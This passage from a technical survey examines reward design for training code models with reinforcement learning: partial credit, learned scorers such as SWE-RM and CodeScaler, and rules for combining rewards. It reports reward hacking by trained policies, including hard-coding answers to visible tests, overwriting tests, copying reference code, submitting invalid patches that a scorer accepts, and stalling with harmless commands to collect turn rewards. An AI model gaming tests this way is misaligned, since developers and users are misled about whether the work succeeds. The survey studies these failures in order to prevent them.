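The cheating also spread to ordinary programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the trained policies problems from HumanEval and LeetCode, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had cheated, and its verdicts showed moderate to substantial agreement with human judgments. The policies cheated in 17% to 41% of HumanEval solutions and 10% to 14% of LeetCode solutions. Before this training, two of the three models had cheated in only 3% and 4% of HumanEval solutions.

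Some of these solutions resemble the exploits described above. One policy had to find the largest proper divisor of a number and always returned 1, because that was the answer in both visible tests. A constant like this would score well on complexity. Another policy had to add up squares and wrote a separate branch for each visible input with the expected output hard-coded, which shows that a program can have many branches without solving the task.

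Khalifa and colleagues found two fixes that preserved honest performance. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the policy solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any fix. Penalising tampering during training brought cheating below 20%, and the strongest penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Prompts that forbade tampering also stopped most of the cheating, but the strictest version reduced honest success to zero.

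### Could partial credit reduce cheating?

A model gains most from reward hacks when it rarely solves the task honestly. *Kevin* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write fast programs for graphics processors, but the model often copied or called the reference implementation instead of writing its own. When every honest attempt failed, the copies were probably the only attempts with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation then reinforced them strongly. The project switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could solve more of the tasks. This model used a subtler shortcut. It optimised the trivial operations and left the expensive ones to the existing library, so the project gave zero reward to any program that used the library's functions.

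The study of machine-learning agents attributes a similar failure to sparse reward. One task was to extract the words that express a tweet's sentiment. The agent wrote the competition's scoring formula into its program and searched each tweet for the phrase that scored best, instead of training a model. The reward gave no credit for a partial honest solution, so the agent had little incentive to work towards one rather than take this shortcut.

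Partial credit for honest attempts could therefore weaken the incentive to hack. If a fifth attempt that overwrites the tests joined attempts A to D, it would get an advantage of +2 with binary reward. With pass-rate reward, the honest attempts would also earn some reward, and the hack's advantage would fall to about +1.44. That would still be the highest in the group, so partial credit would slow the spread of the hack without preventing it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two rewards on coding problems where Qwen3-4B could overwrite the tests. Hacking took hold slightly later with credit for each test passed, but the difference was not statistically significant.

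### What separates exploitable from robust credit

A model can exploit partial credit when a program that makes no progress can outscore one that does. In the Lua experiment, a draft that printed "0" outscored a serious program that crashed, as attempt A does because of a missing import. Under Dai and colleagues' original reward, a program scored higher with padding than without it. Making the partial reward smaller offers little protection, because GRPO can enlarge it again.

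A developer can test for this fault before training by scoring worthless programs, such as an empty function, a fixed answer and a failed program full of comments. Staged rewards do badly on this test. In *CodeRL*, a program that prints a fixed wrong answer gets a reward 19% of the way from that for a crash to that for a full pass. The figure is 20% in the Lua experiment and 50% on Sijwali and Saha's scale.

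Credit is harder to exploit when it depends on what the program does in tests that the policy cannot edit, and when repetition earns nothing extra. Averaging credit over lines keeps padding from earning more, and rewarding only changes in progress does the same for repeatedly breaking and repairing code. Giving credit only when the program is correct is stricter, but it removes the signal from groups in which every attempt fails. For code generation, Masud and colleagues recommend a compromise in which process rewards and similarity to a reference are used only to make rewards less sparse, and are kept aligned with the final tests.

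For qualities that no test covers, such as an agent's diagnosis of a bug, a developer has to rely on a judge and watch for signs of exploitation. An easy way to spot them is to record partial and full rewards separately. In the Lua experiment, the partial reward was rising faster than the full reward during training, but a single curve of total reward would have looked like progress.

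## Whether a scorer stays accurate enough as the model it trains changes

A learned scorer can become less accurate during training even if its weights are fixed and it always gives the same program the same grade. The scorer learns from one collection of code, but its rewards then change the code that the model writes, so it has to grade programs that can differ from those it learned from. How much harm this does depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

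### Honest errors and exploited errors

Suppose a scorer accepts a share h of the attempts that work and a share f of those that don't. A policy with a true success rate of p then earns an average reward of

f + (h − f) × p.

If the errors fall evenly across all kinds of attempts, as a scorer's errors on unfamiliar code do, the policy can raise this average only by raising p. With h = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the scorer makes many mistakes, but a working program still earns 0.5 more on average than a broken one. Training is slower than with perfect grades, but it still pushes the policy toward working programs.

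A policy can exploit a scorer's errors only if they cluster in particular kinds of program. Suppose half of all attempts work, and the scorer accepts only those and one kind of broken program that makes up 1% of attempts. About 98% of the accepted programs work (50 out of 51), but training reinforces both kinds equally. If the policy later writes working programs 60% of the time and the broken kind 30% of the time, only 67% of the accepted programs work. The scorer hasn't changed, but the policy now produces far more of the code the scorer misjudges. This can look like deliberate cheating, but it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

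One way to separate a scorer's ordinary errors from those a model has learned to exploit is to test the scorer on code from models that never trained against it, where all its errors are ordinary. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check for a scorer that grades unit tests without running them. The scorer predicts whether a new test will run without errors, cover more lines of the program and catch more deliberately planted bugs. It learned from tests written by people and by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

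On a validation set from separate projects, the scorer reached an F1 of 0.69 in predicting whether a test would run. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses.) On newer projects, with tests written by six other models, F1 fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, depending on the programming language. The errors also varied with the model that wrote the tests, which matters because a policy halfway through training is, in effect, another new author. The scorer estimated that 33% of GPT-5's tests were useful, close to the true 36%, but it estimated 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the true figure was 8%.

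A student project at Stanford had a similar result, though it covers a single machine-learning task. The students trained a scorer on pairs of programs from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. It picked the better program in 63% of new Kaggle pairs but in only 52% of pairs written by their own policy, barely better than guessing. Part of the drop is probably because the policy's programs were often near-duplicates, which are harder to tell apart.

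### Two scorers that looked equally good

A scorer can do well at picking the best of many attempts, which is how developers often judge scorers, and still fail as a training reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two scorers for software agents. Picking the best attempt raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points with verifier A and 4.5 points with verifier B. In reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with verifier A as the reward, while training with verifier B became unstable and collapsed.

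The invented example below shows how this can happen. Two scorers grade the same five attempts at one task, and the advantages follow GRPO's formula.

| Attempt | Tests | Scorer X | Advantage | Scorer Y | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.9 | +1.35 | 0.9 | +1.08 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.8 | +1.04 | 0.2 | −1.82 |
| 3 | Fail | 0.3 | −0.49 | 0.8 | +0.66 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.2 | −0.80 | 0.7 | +0.25 |
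| 5 | Fail | 0.1 | −1.10 | 0.6 | −0.17 |

Both scorers pick attempt 1, which passes, so they look equally good. But training uses all five grades, and with scorer Y, the update penalises a working program most and reinforces two broken ones.

Shum and colleagues therefore add two measures. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has six success-failure pairs. Scorer X orders all six correctly, for an AUC of 1, and scorer Y orders three correctly, for an AUC of 0.5.

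Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether a score of 0.7 really means a 70% chance of success. It sorts attempts into bins by score and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of attempts in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average score in the bin|.

With two bins, split at 0.5, scorer Y has four attempts in the upper bin. Their average score is 0.75 and their success rate is 0.25, so the gap is 0.5. The lower bin holds one attempt, which scored 0.2 and passed, so the gap is 0.8. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, compared with 0.18 for scorer X. Shum and colleagues use ten bins.

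Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than verifier B's, and its ECE was about a third as large. The two were also trained on different data, though each had 20,000 runs. Verifier A's runs came from several models and task collections, with two successes for every failure, while verifier B's came from one collection and a model other than the policy, with four failures for every success. The comparison shows that a verifier's ability to pick the best attempt is a poor guide to how well it works in training, but it doesn't show which of the other differences caused the collapse.

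The new measures can also mislead, because Shum and colleagues compute them over all tasks together. If the policy solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, a scorer that gives every attempt its task's success rate, without reading the code, has an AUC of 0.90 and an ECE of 0. But all attempts at the same task get the same score, so GRPO makes no update. Shum and colleagues argue mathematically that well-calibrated scores give the same average update as true results, but this example is an exception. AUC computed separately for each task would be a better guide to training with group comparison.

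### How SWE-RM works and what improved it

SWE-RM, the scorer that came out of this work, reads an agent's whole run and the final patch, and answers whether the patch solves the issue. Its score is

probability of YES / (probability of YES + probability of NO).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The scorer is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. It is an outcome reward model, but its reward is dense.

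The team collected more than 400,000 runs by three models, kept about 100,000 usable ones, and labelled them with test results. They removed tasks that no run had solved, because their tests were often unfair.

The gain from picking the best attempt levelled off once the scorer had been trained on about 25,000 runs, but calibration kept improving with more data. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.481 with 500 runs to about a seventh of that with 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 runs, choosing among more attempts could lower the share of solved tasks, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad attempt with an undeservedly high score.

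The ratio of successes to failures in a scorer's training data mainly affected its calibration. The table compares scorers that differ only in this ratio, tested on runs by two policies, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successes to failures | AUC, Flash | Solved by best of 32, Flash | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 62.0% | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 60.8% | 0.132 | 0.157 |
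| 1:2 | 0.789 | 61.0% | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 61.6% | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 60.2% | 0.349 | 0.541 |

A likely reason is that a scorer learns the success rate in its training data. With one success for every eight failures, that rate is 11%, but Flash solves about 52% of tasks and Max 67%. The scores are then too low, especially for the stronger policy. The same drift should occur within a training run as the policy improves. Some of it is harmless, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which cancels any error they all share.

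Some runs are too long for a scorer to read. A scorer limited to 32,000 tokens could grade only 12.5% of the runs, and choosing the attempt it scored highest solved 67.4% of tasks. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could grade every run, and the share of tasks solved rose to 74.4%. Training can lengthen runs, as GRPO did in the SWE-MILE comparison, so a scorer that can read early runs may be unable to read later ones.

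Variety in the training data helped at least as much as a close match to the policy. On Flash's runs, a scorer trained on runs from a mixture of models had an AUC of 0.804 and an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.785 and 0.148 for one trained only on Flash's runs. On Max's runs, training on the mixture again gave the highest AUC, though training on Max's runs gave slightly better calibration and selection.

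When the finished SWE-RM picked the best of 32 attempts, it raised Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% and Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. An older scorer from the SWE-Gym project had almost the same AUC on Flash's runs (0.776, against 0.783 for SWE-RM), but Flash solved only 51.2% of tasks when that scorer picked the attempts. The older scorer can process at most 32,000 tokens, which explains part of the gap. It may also have been better at distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones than at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones.

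### Training with SWE-RM

Shum and colleagues then trained policies with 30 billion parameters, each of which made 16 attempts per task. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way. The policy whose reward added SWE-RM's score to the test result reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the one trained with tests alone. The policy trained with the scorer alone improved faster at first but finished weaker than the one trained with the combined reward. A fourth policy, trained with a poorly calibrated scorer, did much worse. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on four other benchmarks.

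| Benchmark | Tests and SWE-RM | SWE-RM alone | Tests alone | Poorly calibrated scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 32.5 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward scores highest on every benchmark. Its three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance with only 500 tasks, but its leads of 1.5 to 2.5 points over tests alone on the other benchmarks make chance less likely. However, all the scores for each reward come from a single trained policy, so a lucky training run would raise all of them.

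The poorly calibrated scorer is a different model from verifier B. According to Shum and colleagues, it was comparable to SWE-RM at picking the best attempt but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. It was trained on only 5,000 runs, all from one task collection and a model other than the policy. Its results show how much damage a weak scorer can do, but they don't isolate calibration as the cause.

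The weaker final result with SWE-RM alone would be expected if the scorer became less accurate as the policy changed. Shum and colleagues attribute it to inaccurate scores, but they measured AUC and ECE only on fixed sets of runs, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell during training or was too low from the start. Yao and colleagues tracked their rubric judge during training and found that it agreed with the tests less often than it had on earlier runs.

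### When more optimisation makes the result worse

The idea that a learned reward works up to a point and then backfires predates this work on code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised a policy against a learned reward model and measured the policy's quality with a separate "gold" model. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the learned model's score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. The gold score followed a different smooth curve under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n selection. The gold model was also synthetic, so developers can't use the experiment to predict when the peak will come on code.

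*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* predicts that the general pattern will carry over, and some evidence on code supports this. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote a program to raise its score on a public set of evaluations. The public score improved without an improvement on held-out tasks in 26.4% of cases at 10 steps and 57.8% at 100 steps. The score came from running code, so the result concerns imperfect measures in general rather than learned scorers in particular.

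The most direct test of a learned scorer on code is in *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *CodeScaler* trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using only a learned reward, and extended the run from 250 to 650 steps. The share of problems the policy actually solved, measured every 50 steps, rose along with the scorer's grades throughout.

Zhu and colleagues trained their scorer on 52,574 pairs of programs from an earlier run, which had trained the same base model on test results. The scorer therefore had the unusual advantage of learning from code written by a policy at many stages of improvement. They also added pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem, to keep the policy from earning reward with irrelevant code. During training, programs that didn't parse received zero reward, and a penalty kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point. That penalty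 may have delayed a peak in performance rather than prevented it.

Two existing scorers did badly as rewards. In a larger training run without tests, training with SkyworkRM, a general-purpose scorer, collapsed and answers rapidly grew longer. With AceCodeRM, the code scorer that also failed in the VeRPO experiment, performance declined throughout training. The table shows how well each scorer picks the best of eight programs and how well the same policy performs after training with it on a smaller set of problems. The figures are average percentages over four benchmarks.

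| Scorer | Best of 8 | Policy trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |

The policy trained on test results averaged 37.01. The smallest CodeScaler was the worst at picking programs but trained a much better policy than SkyworkRM did. Part of its lead came from giving zero reward to code that doesn't parse. When Zhu and colleagues gave SkyworkRM the same safeguards, its policy's average rose to about 32, still below that of CodeScaler's policy. This supports what Shum and colleagues found on a different kind of task.

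General benchmarks for reward models are no more reliable for predicting training results. On chat data, Shang and colleagues found that a scorer's accuracy on such a benchmark predicted those results much less well than its accuracy on the training prompts did.

CodeScaler still has a bias towards longer programs that a policy might exploit. In groups where its highest-scoring program was wrong, that program was 28% longer on average than the correct top scorers in other groups. In one example, a correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.97 and a wrong one of 661 characters scored 7.53. After 650 steps this bias had not stopped real performance from rising, but a longer run, or one without the penalty, could turn out differently.

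### SWE-World's learned test runner

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports both tolerable errors and exploitation. It replaces the whole environment for running code with language models. One model predicts the output of the agent's commands. Another, the reward model, provides a learned but binary reward. It reads the final patch, a correct reference patch and the tests, then writes an imagined test report and decides whether the patch passes or fails.

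The 32-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the real tests on 75.4% of runs. Its published precision and recall imply that it accepted about 77% of the successful runs and 27% of the failed ones. At those rates, if a policy solved only a quarter of its tasks, about half of the accepted runs would be failures. A reward with many errors can evidently still be useful, since reinforcement learning in this simulated environment raised a four-billion-parameter policy's score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.6% to 30.0% and a 32-billion-parameter policy's score from 52.0% to 55.0%.

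Sun and colleagues also tried a reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. In a comparison on 4,000 training examples, reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. When they trained a policy with the non-reasoning version, the agent's runs became drastically shorter after step 20. Within a few dozen updates, the policy had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the reward model accepted. These solutions were easy to produce, and the reward model's errors were concentrated on them.

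### Retraining the scorer during the run

If a scorer fails because the policy has changed, an obvious remedy is to keep training the scorer on the policy's latest attempts. This addresses both kinds of error, because the scorer trains on the code that was unfamiliar to it and on exploits labelled "fail". The Stanford students' scorer improved from 52% to 69% accuracy on new pairs from their policy after training on only 512 such pairs. They did not complete a training run with the updated scorer as the reward.

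For a PRM, the difficulty is obtaining fresh labels for every step. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that labelling by sampled endings takes about ten times as many rollouts as grading whole attempts. Their method, PRIME, avoids it by computing each token's reward from two language models:

reward of a token = β × log(probability under the scorer / probability under a frozen reference model),

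where β is a constant. If the scorer gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the token earns β × log 2. Added up over an attempt, these rewards give the attempt's total score. PRIME trains this total to predict whether the attempt succeeded, so it needs only one label per attempt. In every round, the policy makes several attempts, a checker grades them, the scorer learns from the grades, and the policy then learns from the token rewards and the final results together.

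Cui, Yuan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, and they describe constantly updating the scorer as key to PRIME's success. PRIME needed 2.5 times fewer samples than training on final results alone and improved performance by 6.9%, but those figures are for mathematics. *Cooper* (2025) also reports that updating a reward model during training countered reward hacking. Its method checks responses against reference answers. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly updating a reward model with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

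Retraining also needs a trusted source of new labels. Tests provide those labels when the question is whether code works, so a scorer that learns from every batch can turn test results into denser rewards but can't replace the tests. CodeScaler shows that a fixed scorer can sometimes do without tests during training, after learning from an earlier run that had them. Where no test applies, new labels have to come from people or a stronger model, and the updated scorer learns their mistakes.

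## Whether the rule that combines partial and final rewards decides the result

The same scorer can help or harm training depending on how its score enters the update. SWE-RM trained a better agent when Shum and colleagues added its score to the test result than when they used the score alone. With the score alone, a broken patch earns more than a working one whenever the scorer ranks the two wrongly. Adding the test result prevents this. A simple test of any combining rule is whether a failing program can ever earn more than a passing one. Some rules that pass this test have still ruined training, because the test doesn't cover how training treats programs that all fail.

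### Weights that keep failures below successes

The reward that Dai and colleagues use meets the condition by a wide margin. With their weights and the averaging over lines described earlier, a failing program earns between −0.25 and 0.25 and a passing one between 0.975 and 1.025. Without the averaging, if every line scored 0.5, a failing program of nine or more lines would earn more than a passing one of the same length.

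SWE-RM's score s lies between 0 and 1, and Shum and colleagues combine it with the test result as follows:

- if the run resolves the issue: 1 + s
- if it finishes without resolving the issue: s
- if it does not finish: −0.5 + s

A failing run can never earn more than a passing one, and it ties only if the scorer gives the failing run 1 and the passing run 0. But an unfinished run with a score of 0.8 earns 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 earned by a finished failure with a score of 0.2. That may be reasonable, since *SWE-Master* found that about a quarter of unsubmitted patches worked.

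Even when every passing program earns more than every failing one, an update can discourage a working program, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. Suppose passing adds 1 to a run's score, three runs pass with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a fourth fails with 0.9. Their rewards are 1.9, 1.9, 1.1 and 0.9, with a mean of 1.45. After division by the group's standard deviation, the third run's advantage is −0.77, although it resolves the issue. With binary reward it would be +0.58. Dai and colleagues' weights largely avoid this problem, because the rewards for their passing programs differ by at most 0.05.

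### Small differences, full-sized updates

GRPO enlarges a scorer's small errors when every attempt fails, which probably caused the trouble in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. For example, four failing programs that score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

Giving the scorer a smaller weight doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight. Dai and colleagues do limit the PRM's influence with weights, but they train with PPO, which doesn't do this division.

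The small constant that implementations add to the denominator hardly matters either. The code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with noisy rewards, adds 0.000001 and uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n. With both choices, the advantages in the example would be about ±1.16 and ±0.39.

Binary rewards limit how much GRPO enlarges reward differences, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows for groups of eight. The standard deviation is 0.5 if half the attempts succeed and 0.33 if only one does, so GRPO enlarges differences about twofold or threefold. Fractional rewards don't keep the enlargement within such a narrow range. In the paper's recommendation task, the reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. In a group with a single hit, an item that one person in 40 had named earned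 the same advantage as one that all 40 had named. Training a three-billion-parameter model this way diverged after about 850 steps. A smaller model trained normally once the method also controlled for length, so the paper treats this as a worst case.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training agents, proves a lower limit on the squared random error in GRPO's updates. For a given amount of noise, the limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the distances between the scores in a group quadruples it.

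One remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The four failing programs would then get advantages between −0.015 and +0.015, while a passing program in a group where half pass would get about +0.5. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that another variant, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups with a standard deviation of zero. This removes all-fail groups under binary reward, but it would keep the four programs above because their scores differ slightly.

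*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the first remedy, leaving out the division, on general chat tasks. This improved results when the reward came from a noisy learned scorer, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. Cui and colleagues avoid the problem in SWE-MILE by adding each action's credit to an advantage that already lies between −1 and 1.

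### Paying the scorer's reward only for working programs

With a gate, the policy receives the scorer's reward only if some condition holds, such as the code passing every test. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), first released as Posterior-GRPO, applies a gate to a scorer that grades the reasoning a policy writes before its code.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B generated the scorer's training data. It wrote out its reasoning for a problem, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The scorer learned to rank the improved version above the original and the original above the flawed one, using the same loss as Themis.

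The team also used LiveCodeBench problems to build LCB-RB, a benchmark of 219 pairs, each with one sound and one flawed piece of reasoning. GPT-4o filtered the candidates and two of the researchers checked them. The seven-billion-parameter scorer chose the sound reasoning in 62.6% of pairs, compared with 53.8% before training and 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo.

The reward has three parts:

reward = 1 if the format is right + 1 if the program passes every test + the scorer's grade, from 0 to 1, only if the program passes.

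A well-formatted program earns 1 if it fails and between 2 and 3 if it passes. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with this reward and with the same reward without the scorer's grade.

| Training | Average of all benchmark scores | LiveCodeBench, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| GRPO, tests and format | 54.9 | 58.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 |
| ReCode | 58.5 | 68.3 | 20.8 | 9.7 |

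ReCode scores 3.6 points higher than GRPO on average. On LiveCodeBench, the percentages work out to 46 of 166 problems solved by ReCode and 39 by GRPO, a small difference for one run of each. None of the gain came from hard problems. The gate would produce this pattern, since it adds information only where the policy already succeeds. The scorer contributes nothing if every attempt fails. If every attempt passes, the gated reward is still higher for better reasoning, while binary reward produces no update.

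Fan and colleagues also tried two looser rules with the same scorer for 500 steps. One always added the scorer's grade, and the other multiplied the grade by the program's pass rate before adding it. Both did worse than the strict gate on LiveCodeBench, and plain addition did worst. With plain addition, the average grade approached its maximum within 50 steps while benchmark performance stagnated. The grade rose slowly under the gate, and performance improved with it.

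Plain addition failed here even though a well-formatted failure could earn at most 2, the minimum for a well-formatted success. Shum and colleagues' formula has the same structure, yet it worked well with SWE-RM. This is probably because SWE-RM grades whether a patch resolves the issue, while ReCode's scorer grades the reasoning, which a policy can make look better without improving the program. Nobody has tried both scorers under both rules, but these results suggest that a gate matters most when the scorer is easy to exploit.

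Giving the test result more weight may not be enough in such cases. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often optimises for the easier one regardless of the weights. In its mathematics experiments, rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better than giving correctness more weight.

### A looser gate for software agents

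A strict gate is of little use to a policy that almost never succeeds. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, worked with such a policy, a version of Qwen2.5-3B that solved 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Each run had up to 15 turns and ended with one of four outcome rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Never submits | −2 |
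| Submits an empty patch | −1 |
| Submits a patch that fails the tests | 0 |
| Submits a patch that passes | 10 |

Each turn could also earn a reward of up to 0.4 for a well-formatted action, a successful tool call and the choice of tool. Fixed rules assign these rewards instead of a learned scorer, but combining them with the final reward poses the same problem.

Simple addition again keeps failures below successes, since 15 turns earn at most 6 and a success earns at least 10. But successes were so rare that failures were seldom compared with them. An agent that used all 15 turns and never submitted could earn −2 + 6 = 4, while one that submitted a wrong patch after five turns could earn at most 2. The agent learned to repeat harmless search commands until its turns ran out. The share of runs that ended with a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4% within 100 training steps, while the total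 reward rose.

The team's method, gated reward accumulation (G-RA), gives the agent rewards for single turns only if it submits a non-empty patch, whether or not the patch works. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Runs that submitted | Runs that changed the code first | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
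| Addition, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| G-RA, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| G-RA, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the policy didn't learn to resolve more issues. After 75 steps it submitted something in nearly every run, but about three quarters of those submissions were empty. The experiment is therefore evidence about training stability rather than skill at resolving issues. A stronger policy might have made better use of the same rewards.

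Sun, Li and colleagues also varied the condition a run had to meet to receive rewards for single turns. When every run received these rewards, the share of runs that submitted and the share that changed the code both eventually fell to zero. When a working patch was required, training stayed stable, but these shares rose more slowly than when any submission was enough. A looser condition provides more training signal from failed runs but gives the policy more opportunity to collect rewards without solving the task.

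### When one reward drowns out another

Adding rewards before normalising them has another effect, which the weights don't reveal. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that the reward that varies most within a group has the most influence on GRPO's update. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large,

correlation of a reward with the advantage = standard deviation of that reward / standard deviation of the sum.

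If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.1. The sum has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

For code, the relative influence of the tests and the scorer depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a scorer's grades have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated to the test results. If half the attempts pass, the test results have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation with the total reward is 0.86, compared with 0.51 for the scorer's grades. If only one attempt in 16 passes, the correlations are 0.63 for the tests and 0.78 for the scorer. The scorer then influences the update more than the tests do, even though the developer has not changed any weights.

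Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect in English-to-Japanese translation, where one reward measured accuracy and the other the readability of the Japanese. A Llama model trained with GRPO often returned simple English instead of Japanese, which got a readability score of 0.99 in one example.

The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so every reward has roughly equal influence. GPT-4o-mini preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the original model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO model's. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs were in the wrong language, compared with 5.6% of MO-GRPO's. Correcting the reward itself by adding a large penalty for the wrong language worked about as well, reducing the shares to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO.

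Liu and colleagues' GDPO also normalises each reward separately, then rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch. They report better results than with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code, where the rewards covered passing tests, length and bugs. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also has a drawback. When they tried this on the tool-use task, they found that the model learned to make correct tool calls but not to follow the required format.

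Giving the two rewards equal influence is a disadvantage when one is a reliable test and the other is a noisy scorer. Suppose the four programs still have scores of 0.10 to 0.13, but the first one now passes the test.

| Program | Tests | Score | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.10 | +1.73 | +0.39 |
| 2 | Fail | 0.11 | −0.60 | −1.02 |
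| 3 | Fail | 0.12 | −0.58 | −0.13 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.13 | −0.55 | +0.76 |

If the rewards are added before normalisation, the passing program gets a much larger advantage than the others, and the small differences between the scorer's rewards hardly matter. If each reward is normalised separately, those differences count as much as the test result, and a failing program gets the largest advantage even though the rewards rank the programs correctly.

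A smaller weight on the scorer's normalised grade would correct this. In a group of 16 that contains both passes and failures, no failure can get a larger advantage than a pass if the weight is below about 0.35. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can cause problems when scorers differ in reliability, but leave the choice of weights to future work.

### How the rules compare

The table assumes GRPO's division by the standard deviation and a scorer with some random error.

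| Rule | Can a failure rank above a success? | Signal when every attempt fails | Effect of noise in the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with bounded scores | No, if the weights keep the two ranges apart | Yes | Small when the tests separate attempts, large when all fail |
| Strict gate | No | None from the scorer | Limited to differences between working programs |
| Looser gate | Depends on the size of the rewards | Yes, for attempts that meet the condition | Can affect failures that meet the condition |
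| Separate normalisation, equal weights | Yes | Yes | Large in every group where scores differ |

No rule in the table lets the policy learn from groups in which every attempt fails while also protecting it from a noisy scorer in those groups. Changing the rule during training, as in the two-stage and staged schedules described earlier, doesn't remove this conflict, because the early stages still rank failed attempts by an imperfect measure.

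A developer can also use different graders for failures and successes. Fan and colleagues combined their gate with *CodeRL*'s scale, which ranks failures by whether the program fails to compile, crashes or fails a test. After 400 steps, the policy trained with both solved 27.1% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.3% for ReCode alone and 24.1% for the scale alone, gaps of only three and five problems. It also solved fewer hard problems than ReCode alone (6.9% against 9.7%), although a signal from failures should help most on hard problems.
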